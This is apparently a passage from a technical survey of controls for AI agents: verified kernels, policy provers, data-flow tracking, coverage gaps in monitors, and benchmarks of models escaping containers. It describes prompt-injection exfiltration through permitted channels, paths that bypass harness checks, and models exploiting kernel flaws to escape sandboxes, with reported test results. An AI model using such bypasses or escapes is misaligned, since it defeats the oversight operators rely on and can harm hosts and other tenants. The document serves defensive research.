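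In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) ran agents on the seL4 kernel, with each agent and tool isolated in its own compartment. He tested the design on part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attackers' instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. With GPT-4o mini as the model, attacks succeeded in 48% of runs when the agent could call every function and in 7% when it held capabilities only for the functions its task needed. The kernel blocked all 2,095 calls the model attempted outside those limits. Without an attack, the restricted agent completed 58% of its tasks, compared with 68% for the unrestricted agent. With only 37 tasks, this difference could be due to chance.

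Any mechanism that correctly enforced the same limits should have reduced successful attacks by about the same amount. seL4 could add confidence that a hostile program inside a compartment cannot get around those limits. But the prototype was a debug build, and the proofs do not cover its scheduler or emulated machine. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), which also deploys software on seL4, acknowledges that it does not use the fully verified version. It adds that proving that code meets its specification cannot show that the specification captures what people intended.

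Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses verified isolation in a large commercial service. Its Nitro Isolation Engine is the part of its hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) that separates customers' machines from each other. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced that the engine was generally available on all instances with AWS's Graviton5 processor. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, defines the properties more exactly. Integrity is a safety property, which means that operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of another. Confidentiality is defined by comparing executions, and it means that an observer cannot tell two private states of a machine apart except through information the machine is permitted to release.

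In 2026, Chong, Dockins and colleagues put the models and proofs at about 330,000 lines. Mulligan had described functional correctness "for all operations", but Saidi describes narrower coverage, of the calls that start, run and tear down a virtual machine. Chong and colleagues list other parts that are covered, including some of the handling of memory faults, and say the remaining work includes the virtual interrupt controller and the management of attached devices. The proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, and they also rely on a specification of the processor, according to the Amazon article *Isabelle/HOL*. AWS uses a separate design rule for processor side channels. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, customers never share the caches closest to the processor or threads on the same cores.

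An organisation that runs OpenShell on such an instance has strong reason to believe that its agent cannot read another customer's memory. The proof does not cover the Linux kernel inside the instance, which enforces OpenShell's file rules, or anything the agent is permitted to send over the network.

### What a pass from the policy prover means

OpenShell's policy prover checks whether a policy stays within the ceiling that the organisation has set. If A(P) is the set of requests that policy P allows and A(M) is the set that the ceiling M allows, the check succeeds when A(P) is a subset of A(M), meaning that the policy allows no request that the ceiling forbids. A draft change to OpenShell uses Z3, an automated logic solver, for this check. Z3 can rule out a counterexample without trying requests one at a time, which helps with policies with many wildcards, where a reviewer can easily miss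 what a pattern matches.

The same draft includes an experiment with "narrowness budgets". The prover checks whether a proposed permission would allow more than the current policy does, and scores how much more, so that a narrow permission can fit within a small budget while a broad one triggers a review. This would suit OpenShell because its policies can grow while an agent runs.

A pass proves something only about policies, not about the program that enforces them. The draft limits its conclusion to the parts of the policy language that it models. To apply that conclusion to a running sandbox, an operator must also assume that the supervisor interprets the policy as the model does and enforces it. An endpoint in audit mode, where OpenShell forwards forbidden requests, would break that assumption unless the prover takes the mode into account. The organisation must also have chosen a sensible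 ceiling.

### A comment that obeys every rule

Suppose an organisation lets its agent read one private repository and post comments on a public issue tracker. Both permissions are in the ceiling, and the policy contains nothing else, so the prover passes it. The agent then handles a bug report as follows:

1. It reads the report, which contains an instruction to quote some of the private code in the answer.
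2. It reads the private repository. The policy permits this, and the agent needs the code to diagnose the fault.
3. It posts a comment that includes private text. The host, program, method and path all match the policy, so the supervisor attaches the access token and forwards the request.

The private text is now public, even though the prover's result was correct and the supervisor enforced every rule. A verified kernel would not have prevented this, because the agent never left its sandbox. The comment is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, and it can carry far more data than a bill. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about email. If a policy permits it, an injected prompt can make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. NVIDIA recommends letting an agent fetch data from a web service while blocking upload requests. That works when the agent only needs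 to read, but this agent also has to post comments.

Analyzing the permissions can at least reveal the danger. An early version of OpenShell's prover looked for paths by which data could leave and for policies that were still too broad. Meta's "Rule of Two", as Alhindi describes it, is a simpler test. It allows an agent no more than two of these three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to private data, and the ability to make changes or send information out. The agent in the example has all three.

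Alhindi showed that a team of agents can break the rule even if each member follows it. He built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers and used their capabilities to work out where text could travel. He found that text from an outsider's email could reach agents that saw private records and could act. In 40 trial runs with a malicious note in an email, the note reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and in 7 runs that agent changed a supplier's bank account. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the mail with a simple parser that passed on only the invoice fields, and the note no longer reached any agent. A parser would not protect the bug-report agent, because that agent has to understand what a stranger wrote.

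The organisation therefore has to state a further property. The classical candidate is noninterference: if two runs receive the same bug report and differ only in the contents of the private repository, they must produce identical public comments. This would stop the leak, but it would also forbid the agent from naming the faulty component, since a correct diagnosis depends on the private code. More practical candidates are:

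- The agent posts nothing in public after it has read the private repository. This is Schneider's example again, so a monitor outside the agent can enforce it. The monitor has to remember the read for as long as the agent keeps any files or memory from it. The agent can no longer both diagnose a fault and report it.
- The agent posts only text that a developer has approved word for word. A monitor can enforce this too, but the secret is safe only if the developer notices it in the draft.
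- The agent posts only text derived from sources that the public may read. To enforce this, something has to follow each piece of data from its source to the comment. A network proxy sees only the finished text and cannot reconstruct where it came from.

### Designs that track where data came from

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is an agent design that tracks data in this way. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how it works. A privileged model receives the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes a plan as a small program in restricted Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted content when the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy.

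In the bug-report task, the privileged model would write the steps (fetch the report, find the component it mentions, read the code, draft a reply, post it) before the agent read any untrusted text, so the report could not add a step. The reply would carry the private repository's label, and a suitable policy would stop the agent from posting it in public. An injection could still make the quarantined model return a false answer, such as the wrong component. The trusted computing base now includes the interpreter, the policy, the labels on the original data and the planner.

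*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and kept task performance "comparable". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, gives a more cautious assessment, predicting that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, so that software can check a plan's properties before the plan runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* questions whether Python is a good basis for such checks, because features like dynamic typing make it hard to determine in advance where information can flow.

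*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses Scala, a language whose compiler can track which resources a piece of code may use. The model writes each action as code, and the compiler checks the whole action before any of it runs. Confidential data sits in a wrapper, and only functions that have no network or file access can work on the contents. This guarantee assumes that the compiler, the runtime and the surrounding program are correct. It also requires the operator to turn on a "safe mode", because otherwise the code can start outside programs that the checks don't cover.

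LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 customer-service tasks with one model, while an ordinary agent using the same model solved 90.0%. That 14-point gap would matter a good deal to most businesses, though Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". With a weaker model, LACUNA solved 29.1% and the ordinary agent 33.2%. Some of the gap is probably because models have had less training in writing typed code than in calling tools, and Zhao and colleagues expect better prompts or further training to narrow it.

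Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, examines what designs like these prove about leaks. Noninterference would reject any assistant that is supposed to disclose something, so Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it lets an attacker distinguish two values of the user's data only when the reference agent would too. An assistant that sends its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting passes this test, even if an injection triggers the sending, but it fails if an injection can also make it include a password-reset code.

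Dongol proved or refuted this property for 25 small example agents and checked the results in Isabelle/HOL. His main theorem covers a "fence", in which the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. With this fence, the agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, against an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. Withdrawing the tools later can leave a gap. In the bug-report task, the fence would remove the agent's ability to comment as soon as it opened the report.

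His other verdicts depended on small details. Labels like CaMeL's protected his two-model example against every attack in the formal model, but the agent leaked if the attacker could see which requests the monitor refused. It also leaked if the plan took different steps depending on a labelled answer, since the choice of steps can reveal information. Approving the next message, whatever it contained, was insecure because an injected call could use up the approval. Approving the exact message prevented the leak unless the attacker could observe timing.

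The definition also allows some behaviour an organisation might object to. Suppose an assistant is designed to say whether a guess at a secret is correct. An injection that reveals the whole secret still counts as relatively secure, because for any two possible secrets, some guess would have distinguished them. Dongol gives a stricter version for users who care how much a single query reveals.

The biggest restriction is that the theorems need a plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted content. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no reference to compare with. The model does choose every call in the basic loop of OpenClaw and the common coding agents. An organisation that wants this kind of proof will therefore probably have to change how its agent works, not just add a sandbox around it.

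### Whether a permitted action serves the user

Advocates of deterministic enforcement hold that an agent's limits should not depend on the model. NVIDIA argues that an agent "cannot govern itself" and that security belongs in the infrastructure where the agent runs. Alhindi cites an argument by Tegmark and Omohundro that control over capable AI should rest on proof, because testing against known attacks gives little evidence about attacks that a more capable model might find. If a program has no route to a file, a more capable model or a more persuasive injection won't create one.

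Alhindi's results support this. In a further test, he replaced the model with a script that made every call an attack required, as an attacker in full control of the agent could. The kernel still stopped 181 of 248 attacks (73%). Training a model to resist injections would not have stopped any of these attacks, because the test did not use a model.

The other 67 attacks show the limit of the approach, because they used only functions that the user's own task required. When the attacker worked through the model instead, about half of the successful attacks used the payment function that the agent had for paying a bill to pay the attacker. This was close to a best case for the defence, because Alhindi took the permissions from the benchmark's reference solution to each task. An organisation that has to grant permissions before it knows the task would probably grant more.

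Rules about arguments and data sources can narrow the gap. For instance, CaMeL can block a payment if the recipient's details came from an email. But suppliers sometimes change banks and may well announce it by email, so the same rule would block genuine changes as well as fraudulent ones. Dongol found the same problem in his examples. The agent with CaMeL-style labels refused even the honest reply, whereas approval of the exact message let it through. Somebody then has to judge the message, which for a new bank account might mean phoning the supplier on a number that did not come from the email.

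## Which actions the controls check

A monitor can enforce a policy only on the actions that reach it, which is why Anderson required that a monitor always be invoked. To test whether a control meets this requirement in a particular installation, someone can run a known set of actions and record which ones the control evaluates. Comparing the actions run with the actions evaluated gives the control's coverage.

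Checking every action is manageable on an ordinary operating system because programs reach files and networks through one well-defined interface, the system calls. *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) automatically analysed the Linux source code to verify that operations on key kernel data pass through a security check. Landlock, which enforces OpenShell's file rules, plugs into the framework examined in that paper, so those rules benefit from that kind of work. Agent frameworks have no equivalent interface. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that each skill can bring its own way of reading files or browsing the web. NemoClaw narrows file access and keeps credentials away from the agent, but someone can still register arbitrary tools or redirect a trusted tool to an untrusted implementation.

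### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, set out to list every path by which a model's decision can take effect. They worked from real frameworks, had AI models propose and review candidates, and identified 15 paths. Several appear in the bug-report task: a request to a tool server over the web, a shell command, and a network connection that the tests open on their own. Others are easier to overlook, such as a process that keeps running after its command has returned, or a job that a scheduler starts later.

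They also identified eight placements for a control, from none at all to the operating-system kernel. Each pair of path and placement has one of these outcomes:

- Checked: the action crosses a point where the control evaluates it, and the control then allows or denies it.
- Bypassed: the action takes effect without meeting a check or a block.
- Prevented: something outside the policy, such as a network filter, closes the route.

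Whether a control checks an action sometimes depends on the installation. For example, the harness checks a sub-agent's actions only if the sub-agent shares the harness's dispatcher (the part that carries out tool calls) or inherits the harness's settings. The third column of the table omits these conditional cases.

| Placement | What the control can inspect | Derived: paths checked, of 15 | Measured with 15 test actions |
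|---|---|---|---|
| No control | Nothing | 0 | Nothing checked |
| Gateway for web-based tool calls | Full content of each request | 1 | Only web-based tool calls checked |
| The same, with other network traffic blocked | As above | 1, and direct connections prevented | As above, and both direct-network actions prevented |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | As above | 3, and direct connections prevented | Local tool calls checked too |
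| The harness's own permission system | Tool name, arguments, session | 5 | Both kinds of tool call checked |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | Both sets of information | 5 | 7 tool calls checked, 8 other actions bypassed |
| Policy engine inside the harness | Argument values | 5 | Both kinds of tool call checked |
| Kernel | Files, addresses, process history | 13 | 7 actions checked, 8 bypassed, including every tool call |

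The derived column comes from reasoning about designs. By that reasoning, five paths bypass every placement except the kernel:

- File and network operations that the harness process performs directly.
- Traffic through a helper program on the same machine.
- Jobs handed to a scheduler or a background service.
- Processes that outlive the command that started them.
- Requests that a tool server sends back to the harness.

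The first item may be too pessimistic. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's built-in file tools as an example, but Anthropic says those tools follow permission rules. The harness therefore checks the call, even if nothing examines the file operation that follows.

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls outside the kernel adds information but no coverage. This is true for the five paths, because no placement outside the kernel covers any of them, but it goes a little too far as a general statement. For example, harness permissions do not check direct network connections, and adding a network block closes that route, although guardscope counts this as prevention rather than coverage.

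### Comparing a control's log with the kernel's

To test the derived outcomes, guardscope replays 15 fixed actions through a real harness. No language model takes part, so every run contains the same actions. Before measuring, guardscope issues one action that the loaded policy must deny, and continues only if the control refuses it and logs the refusal. Otherwise a control that was still starting up would look like one that agents can bypass.

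A separate sensor, Tracee, records what happens in the kernel, and guardscope compares the control's log with that record. If the log reports a denial, guardscope accepts it only if the kernel record shows no trace of the action. A control's own log is not enough. For example, Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that the audit trail of its Agent Governance Toolkit records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded.

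Toyoda and colleagues used a module of that toolkit as their main gateway. They ran all eight placements with Pi, an agent harness, but tested OpenClaw only with the simplest gateway, where its counts matched Pi's exactly. This is some evidence that the gateway result doesn't depend on the harness, but they did not measure OpenClaw's own permission system.

Harness permissions and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls against policy. The other eight actions (file writes, process starts, direct connections and access to credentials) took effect without any policy check.

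The result was nearly the reverse at the kernel, where the control was ActPlane, which attaches small checking programs to points in the Linux kernel called hooks. ActPlane checked and allowed six actions, and denied one by killing a new process as it started. All seven tool calls bypassed it, as did one network message of a type for which it had no hook. Toyoda and colleagues had derived that a kernel control can check both kinds of tool call. They consider this confirmed because they read the kernel row as an upper limit, with actual coverage depending on which hooks a product installs. On that reading, 13 of 15 is the most a kernel control could check, and a buyer can't infer any particular product's coverage from it.

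ActPlane also ran in a mode that relies on tracepoints. According to *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tracepoints let the system observe an operation and kill the process afterwards, but refusing an operation in advance requires a different kernel facility. Killing a process does not recall a message it has already sent.

Harness permissions covered the seven tool calls, ActPlane covered seven of the remaining eight actions, and the network block stopped the last one. Combining the three seems sensible because together they would probably have checked or blocked all 15 actions, though nobody ran them together.

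These 15 actions test only four of the 15 paths: web-based tool calls, local tool calls, direct operations by the harness and direct network connections. The findings for the other 11 rest on analysis alone. Those 11 include four of the five paths that supposedly bypass everything but the kernel, and ordinary shell commands that a harness dispatches, which are probably the path a coding agent uses most.

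Toyoda and colleagues did not measure OpenShell, which combines two of their placements by intercepting connection attempts at the system-call level and then reading the web requests in a proxy. In principle, this should cover network connections from any process in the sandbox, including one that outlives its command. A run like guardscope's could test this for a specific release and would be better evidence than NVIDIA's statement that every action passes through policy enforcement.

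### Content at the gateway, breadth at the kernel

A gateway receives the whole tool call, so it can tell a request to read an issue from a request to delete a repository, but only for calls that pass through it. A kernel control covers far more paths but has much less information about each action. It can record that a process opened a certain file, but not which tool call or session this belonged to or what the data meant. It also records activity from programs unrelated to the agent.

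Zheng and colleagues measured how many violations the gateway misses by checking only tool calls. They took 38 rules from real software projects, such as "run tests before committing", and had an agent produce five sequences of actions for each. Two sequences complied with the rule, and three broke it directly in a tool call, inside a script, or inside a file that looked harmless. Controls at the tool-call level detected between 34% and 40% of the violations, while ActPlane detected 77%. All the controls detected direct violations about equally well, but those at the tool-call level detected almost none of the hidden ones.

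ActPlane missed the remaining violations mainly because the model that translated the rules into ActPlane's policy language made some of them too narrow. The model made others too broad, which caused ActPlane to interfere with permitted work in 18 of 76 compliant sequences. The tool-level controls interfered in 24 to 28 of the 76.

Zheng and colleagues guarantee only that ActPlane checks every event that reaches one of its configured hooks. A rule that matches a program by name won't match a different program that does the same thing, although that program's file and network operations remain visible.

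*AgentBouncer* (2026) is designed to combine broad coverage with checks on what an action means. It intercepts system calls before the kernel carries them out, settles common cases quickly, and passes the rest to a language model, which uses the task and the current tool call to judge whether the operation is necessary and safe. Kernel controls normally lack this context, but these decisions then depend on a model that can be wrong.

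### Gaps that appear in ordinary products

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only some of the product's tools. Anthropic states that it covers shell commands and the processes they start. The file and web tools follow separate permission rules, while hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access. Hiding a file from sandboxed commands therefore does not hide it from the agent's own file reader. The sandbox is also off by default. If it is turned on but cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless another setting forbids this. Anthropic's remedy for the uneven coverage is to run the whole program inside a container or virtual machine, which puts all of these tools behind one boundary.

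These gaps can differ between products. Li and colleagues found boundaries that one coding tool enforced and another did not, so measuring one tool gives weak evidence about the others.

Pausing an agent for approval does not always pause its other actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all five that offer approval before an action, when an approval request and another action belonged to the same step, the framework paused only the branch with the request. The other action took effect before the person answered, so a rejection came too late to stop it.

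How often this problem occurs depends on how the model arranges its work. Real models triggered it in 215 of 1,200 runs on tasks designed to expose it. In more natural customer-service tasks, they made changes one at a time and did not trigger it. Khan built an external gate that holds every action until the person decides, and proved properties of a formal model of the gate's core. The gate stopped all the measured violations, but Khan states that this depends on every action with side effects passing through it. An operator who installs the gate therefore still needs evidence that all such actions do.

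That evidence is only as reliable as the list of paths behind it. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an experimental operating system whose kernel checks agents' tool calls. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the kernel checked all 123 paths. Son later rebuilt the test and listed 59 paths, six of which reached protected resources without a check. He withdrew the original claim and published the exceptions, which makes the new figure more credible than the old 100%. Anyone who reports a coverage percentage should publish the list of paths with it.

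### Checked and still wrongly allowed

In guardscope, "checked" means only that a control evaluated the action. The control may have allowed it because the policy was wrong, or because there was no policy. If nobody loads any rules into Microsoft's toolkit, it allows every action, and its dashboard can still display the agent as "governed". guardscope's preliminary test would catch this, because it requires the control to deny an action before measurement starts, but it would not catch a policy that denies one test action and allows too much otherwise. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists policies that are valid in form but too permissive among the remaining risks.

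Harm can also come from a sequence of actions that were each correctly allowed, as when the agent read private code and then quoted it in a public comment. Both actions would count as checked, and Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit does not detect such combinations. A guarantee requires checking every action and having rules that distinguish acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, but for some requirements no such rule exists.

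### How many requirements a fixed rule can enforce

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many requirements symbolic guardrails can handle. These guardrails are fixed checks in program code, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

Hong and colleagues began with 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no security or safety requirements, and 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven stated requirements precisely enough to verify. The researchers chose two of those seven, one covering airline customer service and the other an in-car voice assistant. They also added a medical-records benchmark and had language models write its requirements.

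The statements included 126 requirements on the agent. Fixed rules could enforce 93 of them, or 74%: 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical records. Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93. Only five needed rules about the order of events or the flow of data, the kind that much of the research on agent security develops.

They then ran agents with and without the rules. Both groups of agents had the full policy in their instructions.

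| Tasks and model | Tasks with a violation, without rules | Tasks completed, without rules | Tasks completed, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o (50 tasks) | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 (50 tasks) | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 (100 tasks) | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 (300 tasks) | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The rules did not reduce task completion, whereas LACUNA reduced it by 14 points with its stronger model. The gains in the last two rows are statistically significant, but those for the airline could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a clear error message lets an agent try a permitted alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result. ActPlane's results fit this suggestion. When Zheng and colleagues replaced its explanations with a bare refusal, agents returned to compliance after 31% of detections instead of 98%.

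With the rules on, violations necessarily fell to zero, because the same checks that defined a violation also blocked it. The experiment covered only the requirements that Hong and colleagues had managed to turn into code, which were 23 of the 34 enforceable ones for the medical records. The violation rates with the rules off are more informative, because they measure how often a model broke a rule it had been told to follow. Both models are now old, and newer ones probably break fewer rules.

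The 33 requirements that rules could not enforce mostly concerned tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation and common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to judge what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues note that a developer could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation". Code can enforce that, but it would also block compensation for customers who ask in other words.

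The 74% applies to agents with a narrow job and a short list of tools. Such an agent can cancel a flight only through the cancellation tool, so a check inside that tool covers every cancellation. If the agent also had a shell and the database password, the check would cover only one of several ways to cancel a flight. OpenClaw and the coding agents have similarly broad access, and none of the benchmarks for general-purpose agents included verifiable rules that applied across tasks.

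The nearest comparison for coding agents comes from Zheng and colleagues, who extracted 1,361 policies from instruction files in 64 popular software projects. Many of these policies concern style and procedure, so the shares are not directly comparable with the 74%. A kernel control could in principle enforce 45% of the policies. Another 38% required inspecting the contents of files, and 17% concerned only reasoning or communication. Among the policies with effects a system could observe, only 26% named the exact commands and paths that a rule needs. Enforcing the rest requires knowledge of the project, such as which command runs its tests. ActPlane lets the agent fill in these details, since it has already read the project. Zheng and colleagues promise security only for rules loaded before the agent starts. They regard rules the agent writes during a task as help for a cooperative agent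 that makes mistakes.

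## Controlled tests of isolation

Landlock, ActPlane's hooks and similar controls work only while the kernel underneath them is intact. If an agent can break out of its sandbox or take over the kernel that enforces its limits, checks on its ordinary actions no longer help much. Researchers can attack a sandbox in a laboratory and record whether the attack gets out. The results depend heavily on the barriers each kind of sandbox uses.

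### What stands between the agent and the host

A container is a group of ordinary processes on the host. The host's kernel restricts which files, processes and networks they can see, and filters such as seccomp limit which system calls they can make. The allowed calls still go to the host's kernel, so an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw in the kernel code those calls can reach. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox, describe such a workload as "only one system call away from host compromise".

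gVisor puts a second kernel in between. This is a program called the Sentry, which reimplements Linux's system calls in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors, and answers the workload's calls itself. The Sentry sometimes needs the host's help, for instance to read a file, but it makes only a short list of calls and runs under strict filters of its own. According to its developers, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which have no code in common.

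A virtual machine gives the workload a complete guest kernel. The processor isolates the guest from the host and transfers control to the hypervisor only on certain events. MicroVMs use the same hardware isolation but emulate fewer devices, which leaves less code to attack. Firecracker, a widely used microVM, splits the hypervisor's work between KVM, which is part of the host's Linux kernel, and a small monitor program. In production, a helper called the jailer confines the monitor with the same kinds of restrictions that containers use. An attacker who exploits the monitor still faces those restrictions, but a flaw in KVM can give an attacker direct access to the host's kernel.

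Both parts can have flaws. Red Hat's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-53359* describes a KVM flaw that might let someone with administrator rights inside the guest reach the host. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this Anthropic model found a memory-corruption flaw in a production monitor written in a memory-safe language. A guest could easily use the flaw to crash the host, but the model failed to build a working escape.

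| Technology | Between the workload and the host | What must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Restrictions that the host's own kernel enforces | The host's kernel, or the software that sets up containers |
| gVisor | A second kernel, which runs as a tightly restricted program | Both the Sentry and the host's kernel |
| MicroVM (Firecracker with its jailer) | A guest kernel, the processor's virtualisation hardware, KVM and a small, confined monitor | KVM, or the monitor together with the restrictions around it |
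| Full virtual machine | A guest kernel, the same hardware, a hypervisor and usually more emulated devices | The hypervisor or the device emulation |

No technology in the table protects host files that the operator deliberately passes in. The technologies also depend on the host and the processor to defend against hardware side channels.

The order of the rows is only a rough ranking. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the "gold standard of workload isolation", but gVisor's *Security Model* warns that virtualisation hardware alone does not make a system more secure. Security also depends heavily on how complex the device emulation is and whether anything confines it. The tests below don't show how gVisor compares with virtual machines, because none of them reports a result for gVisor.

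The reference architecture in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), designed for agents on Kubernetes, runs model-written code under gVisor or under Kata Containers, which gives each pod a lightweight virtual machine. Practice is often looser. *Sandman* (2026) describes a production model-training service that runs the models' code as root, in ordinary containers that share a kernel with other workloads. The team had first used a managed service, which at the time offered one sandbox size, no custom images and, by default, 1,000 simultaneous sessions per account. One of the team's later training campaigns needed up to 1,728.

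A stronger boundary helps only if the workload runs inside it. gVisor's developers point out that an attacker might exploit the software that launches containers to start one without gVisor. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) therefore requires any claim of containment to come with a record that the control was active during the run.

### Eighteen planted weaknesses

SandboxEscapeBench, from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how well language models break out of containers. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, built 18 tasks, each around a known weakness in one of three layers:

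- Orchestration (4 tasks): faults in Kubernetes or its configuration, such as an account with too many permissions.
- Runtime (8 tasks): mostly containers with excessive privileges or direct access to the host, plus known flaws in the software that starts containers.
- Kernel (6 tasks): mostly known flaws in old versions of Linux.

Each container runs inside a virtual machine, so the test is safe to run because a model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine. The model succeeds if it submits the contents of a text file stored in the virtual machine but outside the container. It gets a shell, usually with root rights inside the container, and an instruction to escape, but no hint about the weakness. Nobody monitors the model or tries to stop it. A security expert rated the tasks from 1 (an obvious misconfiguration) to 5 (a kernel exploit or something similarly sophisticated).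 Two others rated them independently, and their ratings never differed from the first expert's by more than two points.

In the first round, each model made five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that models process) per attempt. The best performers, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, escaped every time at difficulties 1 and 2, and in 40% of attempts at difficulty 3. Many attempts cost about a dollar. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful escape used a publicly disclosed weakness, and that AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations.

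Marchand and colleagues report no successes at difficulties 4 and 5, but their full results show Opus 4.5 succeeding in two of five attempts at one level-5 task. They add that Opus 4.5 escaped in that task by exploiting a kernel flaw other than the intended one, which may explain the mismatch.

Even the genuine zeros are weak evidence that a model can't do something. A model that fails 15 times out of 15 could still have a true success rate of up to about 20%. Each doubling of the token budget also raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so a model that fails a task at one budget may succeed at a larger one. Some models also stopped trying before their budget ran out, as GPT-5.2 did in 92% of its failures. It succeeded in 27% of attempts, against 50% for the older GPT-5, and better instructions might raise its success rate.

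### From ten tasks to all eighteen

AISI announced the benchmark on 23 March 2026. Fifteen days later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which solved all 18 tasks at least once. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had solved ten.

| Difficulty | GPT-5 (2.5 million tokens) | Claude Opus 4.5 (2.5 million) | Claude Opus 4.6 (100 million) | Claude Mythos Preview (100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
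| 1 (3 tasks) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 (3 tasks) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 (7 tasks) | 41% | 41% | 69% | 86% |
| 4 (2 tasks) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (3 tasks) | 0% | 14% | 33% | 87% |
| All attempts | 49% | 52% | 66% | 84% |

These percentages come from the full results. The paper's main text gives Opus 4.5 a lower overall rate (49%) and no successes at difficulty 5. Part of the jump is probably due to the token budget, which was 40 times larger per attempt for the newer models. But Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro had the same budget as Mythos Preview and succeeded in 66% and 68% of attempts, so Mythos Preview was also better at escaping.

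The model failed to escape in 14 of its 90 attempts, each time by crashing its own sandbox. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access. That is a fair rule for measuring escapes, but crashes can also do harm. Across the newer models, 18 of 75 such crashes made the whole virtual machine unresponsive. On an ordinary container host, a crash like that could take down every other workload on the machine.

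Marchand and colleagues planted a weakness in every task in this benchmark and confirmed with a reference solution that it could be exploited, so the benchmark tests how well attackers can escape containers that have a weakness. The results don't show how often real containers have such weaknesses, or whether a patched and tightly configured one would hold. Mythos Preview's perfect score so far doesn't mean that it can escape any container, and Marchand and colleagues warn against treating the results as the likelihood of a compromise in a defended system.

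If a container has one of these faults, a capable agent that tries to get out will probably find and exploit it for little money. Operators can no longer count on the attacker lacking the skill to do so.

Such faults are easy to leave in place. Marchand and colleagues built a sandbox specifically to study escapes, and models still found four ways out that the researchers had not planned, two of them through default login credentials on the virtual machine. The Record reports that Anthropic's models compromised three real organisations during testing, after someone unintentionally left internet access open.

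Patching removes only known flaws, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also found and exploited previously unknown ones in every major operating system, and wrote exploits that gain higher privileges on Linux. Container isolation depends on the host's kernel having no flaw the attacker can use, which is now much harder to assume. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with container restrictions inside it.

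### The same tasks against a hypervisor

Edera, which sells hypervisor-based isolation for Kubernetes, tested its own product against the 18 scenarios. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that the product blocked 16 and mitigated one. The remaining attack worked because the operator had mounted the host's files into the virtual machine. Edera reasonably treats this as a configuration mistake, but it means that operators still need to check the configuration when they use a hypervisor.

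Edera ran 14 of the scenarios live and assessed the other four without running them. Some of the passes are only weak evidence for hypervisors. For example, exploits for several old kernel flaws fail against Edera because its guest kernel is too new to contain those flaws, and a container host with an equally new kernel would resist them too. The results for excessive privileges are more informative. When Edera gave a workload every Linux privilege, the workload could use them only on its own guest kernel.

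Edera also gave Claude Opus 4.6 root access, documentation of the product's architecture and several days to find a new way out. The model didn't find one. Edera attributes this to the hypervisor, but the choice of model matters at least as much, because Carlini and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 had a near-zero success rate at developing exploits autonomously. Repeating the trial with Mythos Preview or a later model would provide much better evidence.

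### Red Hat's trial of OpenShell and Kata Containers

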